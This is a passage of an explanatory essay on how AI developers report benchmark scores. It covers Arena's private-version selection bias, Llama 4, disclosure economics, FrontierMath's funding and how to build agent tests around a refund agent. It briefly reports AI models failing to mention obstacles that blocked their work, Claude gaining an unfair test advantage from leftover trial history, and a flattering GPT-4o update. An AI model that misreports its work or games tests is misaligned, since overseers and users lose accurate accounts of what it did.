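| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI compared eight scores reported by developers with its own, and divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, which was between 2.0 and 3.2 points. None of the differences was statistically significant. Developers could have inflated their scores by taking a majority vote among a model's answers over many attempts, as Google had on MMLU, but Epoch AI found no sign of this.

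This is good evidence against large inflation but little evidence about small inflation. With standard errors of that size, the test would flag a single model only if its published score were about four to six points too high. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's. Without Mistral Large, whose figure came from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed, the published scores average 1.1 points higher, with noise of about one point. That difference is consistent with both no inflation and routine inflation of a point or two.

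Epoch AI adds that it checked one model per developer on one benchmark. GPQA Diamond also gives developers fairly few testing choices, since multiple-choice questions require no tools and hardly any harness. A long programming task involves many more choices, and results on CORE-Bench suggest that they can matter far more.

### Chatbot Arena's ratings

Llama 4 Maverick passed Epoch AI's check, but Meta's launch of the model led to the best-known scandal about a published score. The score came from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website where anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site reveals the models' names after the vote.

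Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports and online games. It gives each model a strength π, and the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The software finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and puts them on a scale like that of chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points about 53%. Two models can get comparable ratings without being compared directly, as long as they have opponents in common. The method assumes, among other things, that the results it receives are a fair sample of how each model performs.

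*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the Arena leaderboard did not treat all developers equally. It used data on 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Arena let companies test unreleased versions under false names and publish only the one they liked. In the run-up to Llama 4, the paper counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. It counted ten from Google on the main leaderboard and found none from academic labs.

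Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena and had complained about how Arena treated it. The paper discloses this. Its central argument is statistical, and anyone can check it.

### Picking the best of many versions

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, each with a true rating of 1200, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. Some versions will score above 1200 and others below it, depending on which voters they happen to get. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean, so the company can expect its highest measured rating to be about 1220. Choosing that version adds about 20 points to the company's score, even though the version is no better than the others.

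Real versions differ in quality, so suppose that their true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Measured ratings then vary for both reasons, and their standard deviation is

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points

The winner now reads about 2 × 14 = 28 points above the average version. How much of that is real depends on how much of the variation in the measurements comes from true differences in quality:

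10² / (10² + 10²) = ½

On average, then, the winner is about 14 points better than the typical version, and the other 14 points of its lead are due to luck. A company that publishes the winner's rating has found a better model but overstated how good it is.

The same arithmetic applies to a lab that tries 27 prompts on a fixed benchmark and reports the best result. The lab can avoid inflating its score by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. Google did this in 2023 when it used a separate batch of MMLU questions to set the level of agreement for Gemini's vote.

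### How large the effect is on Arena

Singh and colleagues tried to measure the gain in three ways. One was a simulation in which they generated ratings for a family of versions and recorded the highest. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. By the reasoning above, the measured ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 points to produce the second.

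They also ran two experiments on the live site. First, they submitted the same small Cohere model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Then they submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena (as the organization was then called), disputed nearly all of this. It said that LMArena's policy on private tests had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also said that the 100-point figure came from a spread the critics had chosen arbitrarily. By LMArena's own analysis, a company that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain only about 11 points. The response added that the two identical models' ratings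 did not really differ, because their error margins overlapped.

LMArena has the better argument about the size of the effect. The best of 50 draws is about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible for a model with 3,000 votes. Cohere's two entries had margins of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain more than 20 points. When a company picks among equally good versions, the bias is perhaps 10 or 20 points, depending on how many votes it waits for, so a jump of 100 points would have to come mostly from other causes.

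The identical models scored 1069 and 1052. LMArena is right that the 17-point gap is noise, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because a company allowed to keep the higher score and drop the lower one gets a higher rating from noise alone.

Nobody outside Meta and Arena can say how much Meta gained from testing privately. Singh and colleagues could count the 27 private versions but could not see their ratings, and the data do not show that Meta chose its public version by rating alone.

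### Training on Arena's data

Private testing also gives a company data, because each version it enters collects prompts from Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues found that going from one version to three raised their own share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI received 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. Visitors sent 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 again, word for word, in January.

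To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a mid-sized Cohere model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
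|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score stayed about level. LMArena correctly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the data would make Arena's human voters prefer the model. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, but that correlation comes from models not tuned for the test and may not hold for one that was. The experiment does show that a company with this data can greatly improve a model's performance on Arena-style prompts without improving its performance on exam questions.

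According to Google's Gemini report, Gemini Ultra reached 96.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, after a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to the benchmark's practice questions. Google instead published 87.8%, the score of a version without that training, even though GPT-4 had scored 95.3%.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised the Arena rating of a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it was not the model that people could download. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid this. It adds that Meta gave the version's correct name but did not indicate that the results did not apply to the free version. Arena's organizers published more than 2,000 of the votes for inspection. In a statement that Willison reproduces, they said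 that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized to please voters.

They then tested the version that Meta had actually released. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that this version came 32nd, below models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that had been on sale for months.

Yann LeCun made his remark about fudged results in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. He was leaving Meta to start a company, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* shows that he had little good to say about Meta's AI division. Even so, his claim that different models were used for different benchmarks matches what outsiders had established within days of the launch.

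The problem with Llama 4 is separate from the luck in picking a winner. The rating may have measured the experimental version well. Collecting more votes would have made it more precise, but wouldn't have made it more relevant to someone who downloaded the public version.

### What fresh votes remove

In its 2025 reply, LMArena argued that the bias from private testing disappears quickly because new visitors keep voting. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, is stricter. Any model that a company first tested anonymously gets a "preliminary" rating until it has enough votes from after its public release. The leaderboard lists only models that are, or soon will be, available to the public. A company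 that shows a model on Arena before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the confirmation turns out to be false.

These rules deal with the Llama 4 problem and, over time, with luck. In the example with 27 versions, the winner scored 28 points above average, and 14 of those points were luck. New votes are unaffected by that luck, so a rating based only on them would on average lose the 14 points. If Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation, about seven points of luck would remain after as many new votes as old ones. The launch post comes out on the first day, before new votes can correct the score.

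Fresh votes don't remove the other 14 points, because the chosen version does win more votes than a typical one. LMArena sees nothing wrong with that: "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." This is fair only to the extent that voters' taste is a good guide to quality. The winning version may mainly be better at pleasing people who compare two answers and move on, and new votes from the same kind of visitor can't correct for that. The flattering update to GPT-4o showed that users can prefer a worse model.

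They can't correct for unequal access either. The 2026 policy still allows a company to test many versions in private, see the results, withdraw the ones it doesn't like and receive the conversations to improve its models. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every rating and to limit each company to about three private versions at a time. With three versions instead of 27, the winner in the example would score about 12 points above average, and six of those points would be real. A large lab that tests 27 versions would therefore keep a lasting lead of about eight points over an equally good lab that tests three, however many people vote.

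## Why companies publish some results and withhold others

A company that tests 27 versions of a model, or one model on 50 benchmarks, has far more results than it publishes. The obvious reason to withhold a result is that it was bad. In the early 1980s, economists found that if every buyer assumed this, companies would have to publish nearly everything. AI companies still withhold many results, so some part of the economists' reasoning must not apply to them.

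### Why silence should not pay

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. A buyer knows that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples after the sale. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", the buyer should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. For the same reason, the buyer should expect a box with no label to be empty.

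Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and buyers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. If every company withholds its results, buyers expect average quality and pay $50. A company whose product has a quality of 80 could charge $30 more by publishing, so it publishes, and so does every other company with a product above 50. The products without published results now all lie between 0 and 50, so buyers pay only $25 for them. Companies with products between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing, which lowers the price of the remaining products to $12.50. This process, called unravelling, continues until only a company with a product of quality 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

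Disclosure can't stop before it reaches the lowest-quality product. Smith proves this generally in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, and the proof is simple in this example. Suppose companies withheld results for every product below some quality T. Buyers would pay T/2 for a product without published results, so a company whose product was just below T could nearly double its price by publishing.

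Grossman showed that this works even when the seller has no rival to expose it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, extended the argument to a salesman who has many facts about a product and can reveal or conceal each one, but not misreport it. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts, so the salesman's best response is to reveal every fact. An AI company with 50 benchmark scores is in much the same position. If it published 12, Milgrom's buyer would assume that the other 38 were very poor.

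Grossman assumes that anyone can check the seller's claims afterwards at no cost. Milgrom assumes that the salesman can communicate for free and that the buyer can tell when he is withholding something.

### Where the argument fails for AI

A buyer usually can't tell whether an AI company left out a score because it was bad or because nobody ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers might withhold information that competitors couldn't use. The paper's best-known answer is that some managers have no information and can't prove that, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

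Suppose a quarter of the companies in the example never tested their products, which are worth $50 on average. Tested companies with results below 33 also publish nothing. They are a third of the tested companies, and therefore a quarter of the total, and their products are worth about $17 on average. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they pay about $33, the average across both, for a product without a published result. A company with a result of 40 therefore earns more by publishing it, and one with a result of 20 earns more by withholding it, so no company gains by changing its decision.

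If p is the share of companies without a result, Smith's equation for this case gives the quality below which tested companies stay silent:

T = 100√p / (1 + √p)

Even if only one company in a hundred is untested, any company whose product scored below 9 can withhold the result and pass as untested. For most AI benchmarks, the share of untested companies is much higher. The database behind Reuel and colleagues' *Evaluation Cards* covers 635 benchmarks, and no buyer expects a company to have run them all. A missing score is more suspicious when the company reported the same test for its previous model.

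A benchmark score depends on how the company runs the test. Faced with sceptical buyers, a company with a poor result can look for settings that produce a better one and publish that instead. Buyers can rarely check. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark in their database had only 10.7% of the information their reporting format asks for. The scores were available, but documentation of the benchmark, the origin of the results and the context needed for comparisons was mostly missing.

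Publishing can be costly too. Smith describes a 1983 model by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia, in which every disclosure has a fixed cost. If that cost is $10, companies whose products have a quality below 20 don't publish. Buyers pay $10 for a product without published results, which is what a company with a product of quality 20 would have left after paying to publish. The fixed cost can represent staff time or the harm from releasing the information. *STREAM* is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with the checklist and found that the reports varied considerably. Developers may leave out sample questions that could reveal something dangerous. In that case, the paper suggests that they give the full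 details to an independent third party.

In these examples buyers are uncertain, but they pay what products without published results are worth on average. Real people may not be sceptical enough to do that. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a two-player game. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to the receiver, who then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. By Grossman's argument, senders should show every number except perhaps 1, and a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1.

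Senders showed high numbers but hid low ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about hidden numbers, at least without repeated feedback. Senders' predictions of receivers' guesses were accurate on average, and senders who expected more credulous guesses hid more numbers.

If a quarter of buyers in the example took a silent product to be average and the rest reasoned correctly, companies below 20 would stay silent and receive an average of $20 for products worth an average of $10. Professional buyers may do better than players in a laboratory. But the experiment suggests that scepticism depends on feedback, and people who buy an AI model seldom find out what the unpublished scores were.

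### Why product tests stay private

Unravelling at least predicts that companies will publish their good results, yet they usually keep product evaluations private even when the product does well.

Companies may withhold product evaluations because publishing them can reveal confidential information. To let outsiders check the email assistant's 92% pass rate on 200 stored messages, the company would have to release the messages, which contain customers' names, budgets and complaints. It could write fictional ones instead, but a score on those would be weaker evidence of how the assistant handles real customers. The test may also include tasks for an unannounced feature. A list of failures helps the company's engineers, but a rival's sales team could use it too.

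A good result can also help competitors. Smith explains that the incentive to publish depends on whether good news for a company is good or bad news for its rivals. A lead on a programming benchmark is bad news for rivals, so the company has a strong reason to advertise it. It has less reason to publish evidence that an assistant can profitably handle most sales enquiries, because other companies would learn that the market is worth entering. Firms outside AI behave similarly. Smith cites studies of companies that redacted contracts they had to file with the US securities regulator, withheld the results of individual business segments, and refused to give amounts, places and dates on calls with investors.

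Publishing a test can also make it less reliable, because developers may train on it, sometimes by accident. Interconnects describes this happening with MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. OpenAI had released a training dataset, PRM800K, that included some of the benchmark's test questions. This did OpenAI no harm because it wasn't using those questions as a test, but other developers trained on the dataset and unintentionally cheated on MATH. In another case, researchers asked an open-weight model to invent practice prompts, and some of the prompts it produced matched benchmark prompts for up to 13 words in a row.

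A leaked benchmark embarrasses the company that advertised with it, but a leaked product test is worse because the team can no longer trust the numbers it uses to decide what to ship. Replacing a test is also expensive. In late 2024, Interconnects predicted that the price of a single good evaluation would approach millions of dollars. At the time, OpenAI was offering to run up to seven evaluations a week for free for customers who shared them with the company, which suggests how much it valued other people's private tests.

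Keeping the questions secret doesn't require secrecy about everything else. *The Benchmark Ceiling* separates the two in a model of how a benchmark's validity, B, changes over time:

B(next year) = (1 − δ) × B(this year) + A

Here δ is the share of validity that the benchmark loses, and A is what its maintainers add by renewing it. Publishing live questions raises δ through contamination. Publishing the procedure, such as who wrote the questions and how they were checked for leaks, raises A by making the maintainers more accountable. The paper assumes both effects without measuring them, but the distinction between questions and procedure is useful. The email company could keep every message private and still say how many it used, how it chose them and who graded the answers. Protecting customers and preventing leaks are good reasons to withhold the emails, but they don't explain why a company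 would also withhold its method.

### What is missing from company reports

The best count of what developers leave out covers their models' social effects. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content.

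Developers reported little on these topics, and often superficially. Their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously, but they can't measure everything. Only the developer can say with authority what data went into a model, what its infrastructure consists of, or how it treats its moderators. (Some members of the research coalition behind the study had worked on models or evaluations that it covered, which the paper discloses.)

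The researchers also interviewed developers, who said that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or a rule requires them. This silence differs from the kind Grossman described. Unravelling starts when the best company publishes to get a higher price. If buyers won't pay more for a model that used less electricity, the most efficient developer has no reason to publish its result and may never have produced one, so its silence is not evidence of a bad result.

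Developers are much keener to report capability results than safety results. Reuel and colleagues' *Evaluation Cards* found that the developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks with tools, and for 12.5% on general benchmarks, but for only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Almost every result in the database has only one source, and for safety benchmarks that source is usually an outsider, so the 0.8% figure doesn't mean that outsiders have confirmed nearly all of the developers' safety results.

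Neither count can distinguish a test that a company ran but did not disclose from one that it never ran. Researchers and buyers both face this uncertainty, which is the one in Dye's model. Ho and colleagues compared reported and unreported benchmarks and found no statistically significant sign of inflation, but their comparison doesn't remove the uncertainty because it used scores that somebody had published.

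### How rewards for scores divide a company's effort

A company that expects to publish a score can also prepare for the test long before there is a result to publish. *The Benchmark Ceiling* describes the choice with an equation for the company's payoff:

payoff = R(s) − C(e_q, e_b) − κ(ℓ)

R(s) is the reward for a score s. The company spends e_q on real quality and e_b on gains specific to the benchmark, at a combined cost of C. It can also spend ℓ, at a cost of κ, to influence which questions the benchmark includes.

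The paper doesn't specify how C behaves, so its model can't predict how a company would divide its effort between quality and the benchmark. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) solve a similar problem in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* by adapting a well-known economic model of employees who have several tasks but are paid according to an imperfect measure. In their solution, a lab puts more effort into activities that raise the score more and cost less.

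Suppose each extra point on a benchmark earns a company $4 million. The next point from real improvement costs $4 million times the number of points already gained that way, while the next benchmark-specific point costs $1 million times the number already gained that way. The company pursues each kind until the next point costs as much as it earns, so it stops after one point of real improvement and four benchmark-specific points. The published score rises by five points, only one of which reflects a better product.

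If the reward doubles to $8 million a point, the company gains two points from real improvements and eight from benchmark-specific ones. The score becomes more misleading, but the product also improves more than it did at $4 million a point. Critics of the race for scores tend to overlook this possibility.

However, it depends on the assumption that work on the benchmark doesn't make it harder to improve the product. If both need the same engineers and computing time, a bigger reward for a high score can draw so much effort to the benchmark that the product gets less attention than before. Haupt and colleagues' equations allow for either case, and outsiders don't have the data to determine which one applies to a given lab.

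*The Benchmark Ceiling* also assumes that the reward depends only on the score. That is reasonable for journalists on launch day and investors who will never use the model, but less so for customers, who can cancel the next month if they find that the product is only one point better. Companies therefore gain more from real quality when more of their revenue comes from repeat customers.

Haupt and colleagues used a family of small language models, with four billion parameters each, to estimate the cost of improving the answer to each question in a group of standard benchmarks. Fine-tuning on example answers was cheapest for half of the questions, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, was cheapest for about a third. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, was cheapest for 14%. They conclude that a plain average over all questions steers labs towards whatever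 fine-tuning can improve. That isn't necessarily bad for users, since fine-tuning can teach useful skills. The costs may also be quite different for much larger models.

Labs also differ in what they find easy to improve. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) describes a contest in which each developer turns investment into capabilities differently, and studies how leaderboards based on users' preferences affect the diversity of models.

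The evidence that scores bring in money is too weak to support the models that assume they do. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) states, citing earlier work, that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption. That correlation would exist even if no customers looked at leaderboards, because better AI models both rank higher and sell better. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. This spending suggests that companies expect high scores to bring in money, though it doesn't show that they do, and companies direct their effort according to the reward they expect.

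### The funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI published the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without saying who had paid for it or who had seen the questions. The benchmark consists of original problems that can take specialist mathematicians hours or days, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

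Few people noticed OpenAI's involvement until January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, replied that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI was holding back for independent checks.

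In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness and more computation, and that the two tests used different sets of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, so the result isn't evidence of cheating.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its verbal promise not to train on the problems, so *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far when it concludes that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But a developer that has seen a test can still train towards it, and readers in December 2024 could not allow for this. Milgrom's sceptical buyer assumes the worst about facts that the seller is known to have, and hardly anyone knew that the contract existed.

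The dispute now matters little for comparing the leading models. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest section. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

### Unfavourable results that companies publish

Companies sometimes publish results that make their models look worse. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that in two alignment tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Customers who give long tasks to AI agents would want to know this. OpenAI also reported some better results, including fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and said that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially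 reduced the omissions.

Simple disclosure models have trouble explaining cases like this, in AI and elsewhere. Smith cites a 2020 study of company earnings forecasts that found these models can't explain how often managers volunteer bad news. The models assume that a manager cares only about today's share price. A manager who also wants investors to believe next year's forecast has a reason to be candid now, and one who withholds bad news may be sued when it comes out.

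Both motives plausibly apply to an AI company. Customers would soon have discovered that an agent was leaving out missing files, and OpenAI was better off telling them itself, together with a partial fix. A company's report of a weakness is therefore good evidence about that weakness, but weaker evidence that the company would reveal one that customers are unlikely to discover.

### What the law requires

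Grossman distinguished laws against lying from laws that force a seller to disclose particular facts. US law on performance claims is mostly the first kind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. No general rule requires an AI company to publish its model's poor test results. But an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects the decision to buy.

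In April 2025, the FTC announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the model behind the tool had been trained only on academic writing, and independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. Even a careful test on academic essays would not have supported Workado's claim to customers who wanted to check marketing copy or blog posts. The final order, issued that August, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them.

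In September 2024, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the model made up. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. The state's attorney general said that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

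For five years, the settlement requires Pieces to define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. That comes closer to Grossman's second kind of law, because it makes the company reveal how it produced the number. The settlement binds only Pieces. If the same rule applied to launch posts, a company could still leave out its worst benchmarks, but it would have to publish the prompts, attempts and settings behind the scores it reported.

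## How product teams test quality, and what their tests miss

Most companies keep their product tests private, but some explain how to build such tests. In January 2026, Anthropic published a guide to testing agents, which are AI systems that use tools over many steps to complete a task. The guide draws on Anthropic's own work and its customers'. One of its examples is a support agent handling a frustrated customer's refund request.

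### A test for a refund agent

Suppose an online headphone shop uses an AI agent to answer refund requests. The agent can look up orders, check a customer's identity, read the refund policy and pay out up to $100. Customers have started complaining about the agent, and the team wants to know whether its next version is better.

The team first needs tasks. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple ones taken from real failures, though many teams delay because they think they need hundreds. The team can find these failures in its bug tracker and support queue. A small set is enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects. If a rewritten prompt raises the number of passes from 20 to 32 out of 40, the improvement is probably not due to luck. The same 40 tasks could not detect an improvement of two percentage points, because that is less than one task.

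Each task also needs a pass condition. Under Anthropic's rule, two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on an attempt. "The customer is treated fairly" doesn't meet that standard. Even "Refund within 30 days" can fail it, because one support manager might count from the day the parcel left the warehouse and another from the day it arrived. The shop has to decide which day counts before anyone can grade the agent, so writing the test can expose a gap in the policy. For each task, the team should also write a reference solution, a correct result that passes every grader, to prove the task is possible.

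Five of the shop's tasks might look like this:

| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Broken headphones, $60, delivered 12 days ago | Refund $60 and close the ticket |
| Change of mind, $60, delivered 45 days ago | Refuse and explain the 30-day limit |
| Broken headphones, $240, delivered 5 days ago | Pay nothing and pass the case to a person |
| Customer can't confirm the email address on the order | Pay nothing and reveal nothing about the order |
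| Second request for an order refunded yesterday | Refuse to pay twice |

The support queue will supply plenty of tasks in which the customer is owed a refund but few in which the customer isn't, because people rarely report refunds they weren't owed. The team will have to search its payment records for the second kind. If it doesn't, and 36 of its 40 tasks call for a refund, an agent that refunds every customer will score 90%.

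Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in its Claude app. A test that only checks whether the model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. The team still needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right. The shop should likewise report separate pass rates for requests it ought to pay and requests it ought to refuse.

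The team usually has a second language model play the customer. Every trial should start from a fresh copy of the order database. Otherwise a refund from the first trial would still be on record in the second, and an agent that correctly refused to pay twice would fail. Leftover data can also raise a score. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of code changes from earlier trials.

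Anthropic's refund example combines four graders. One script checks whether the database shows a resolved ticket and a processed refund, since an agent can tell a customer that the money is on its way without having sent it. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. A third enforces a limit of ten turns. The fourth is a language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up.

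The second of those graders should fail an agent that skips the identity check, because the shop requires the check even when the customer turns out to be genuine. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice to grade what an agent produced and not the path it took, since agents often find valid routes that the test's designers didn't expect. But the agent can look up the order before or after it reads the policy, so a test that required one sequence would fail good work.

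A language model that grades conversations needs testing too. Anthropic advises teams to compare its grades with those of human experts, let it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and use a separate grader for each quality being assessed. It also recommends giving partial credit to agents that complete only some of a task. An agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to make the payment is closer to working than one that gives up immediately, and partial credit shows engineers how far it got.

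Someone then has to read the full transcripts of the trials. Otherwise, the team can't tell a bad agent from a bad grader, as the rescoring of CORE-Bench showed. If a strong model fails a task in all of 100 trials, Anthropic suspects the task first. METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found a subtler fault in its own test. Some tasks asked the model to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to *exceed* that score, so models that followed the instructions failed, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

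Sometimes the business has to decide whether the behavior in a transcript is acceptable. In a simulated flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written. Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer, but an airline might disagree. If the refund agent found a way around the 30-day limit, the shop would have to decide whether to change the agent, the test or the policy.

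### Repeated trials

Results vary from run to run, so the team runs each task several times and must choose how to count the results. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is about 98%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is about 42%.

A tool that proposes slogans needs only one success, since the user can pick the best. Most programmers want a working patch on the first try, so the plain 75% is the right figure for them. The refund agent needs to succeed every time.

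The stricter measure matters even more for refusals, since a customer who is refused can open a new chat and ask again. Even if an agent does well in single trials, correctly refusing 95% of the time, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting money they aren't owed (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

These calculations assume that every task has the same success rate, which is seldom true. Two agents can both average 75% on the shop's 40 tasks and need completely different repairs:

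| | Agent A passes 30 tasks every time and 10 never | Agent B passes each task 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 75% | 75% |
| At least one success in three | 75% | 98% |
| Three successes in a row | 75% | 42% |

Agent A probably lacks something specific, such as the rule about orders over $100. Agent B can handle every task, but not reliably, so its engineers might simplify its instructions or add a check before it pays. A team that ran each task only once would see about 75% for both agents.

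### Capability tests and regression tests

A team can use the same kind of task to find out whether an agent can do something new, which Anthropic calls a capability evaluation, or whether it can still do what it did before, which Anthropic calls a regression evaluation. A capability evaluation should start with a low pass rate so that there is room to improve, while a regression evaluation should stay close to 100% so that any drop is a sign that something has broken.

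Tasks move from the capability set to the regression set as the agent improves. The refund agent might at first pass tests on disputes over partly used gift cards 20% of the time. Once it passes nearly every time, the team adds those tasks to the regression set and runs them after every change.

A regression set can raise false alarms. Suppose the agent passes each of 40 tasks 99% of the time. The chance that it passes all 40 in a single run is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of runs will show a failure when nothing has changed. If the team runs each task three times and investigates only tasks that fail at least twice, the false alarm rate drops to about 1%. But a change that cuts one task's success rate to 50% will then go unnoticed half the time.

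A team might pass up a better model because its own capability test has become too easy or too narrow. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because its tests had the model write code in one attempt, while the model's gains were on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built a test in which the model works as an agent, and the improvement became much clearer.

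### Why a total seldom tells a team what to fix

Suppose the refund agent's new version passes 31 of 40 tasks, up from 30. It may have fixed one task and left the rest unchanged, or it may have fixed four and started paying three people it should have refused. The total is the same either way, but in the second case the new version probably shouldn't ship.

In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman describe the same problem with public benchmarks. Developers run a large test such as Terminal-Bench, see the composite score move by a few points and "have no idea why it changed". The model may have guessed at an ambiguous instruction, skipped its final checks or invented a command option. Developers can find out which by reading through the runs, but that takes a lot of work.

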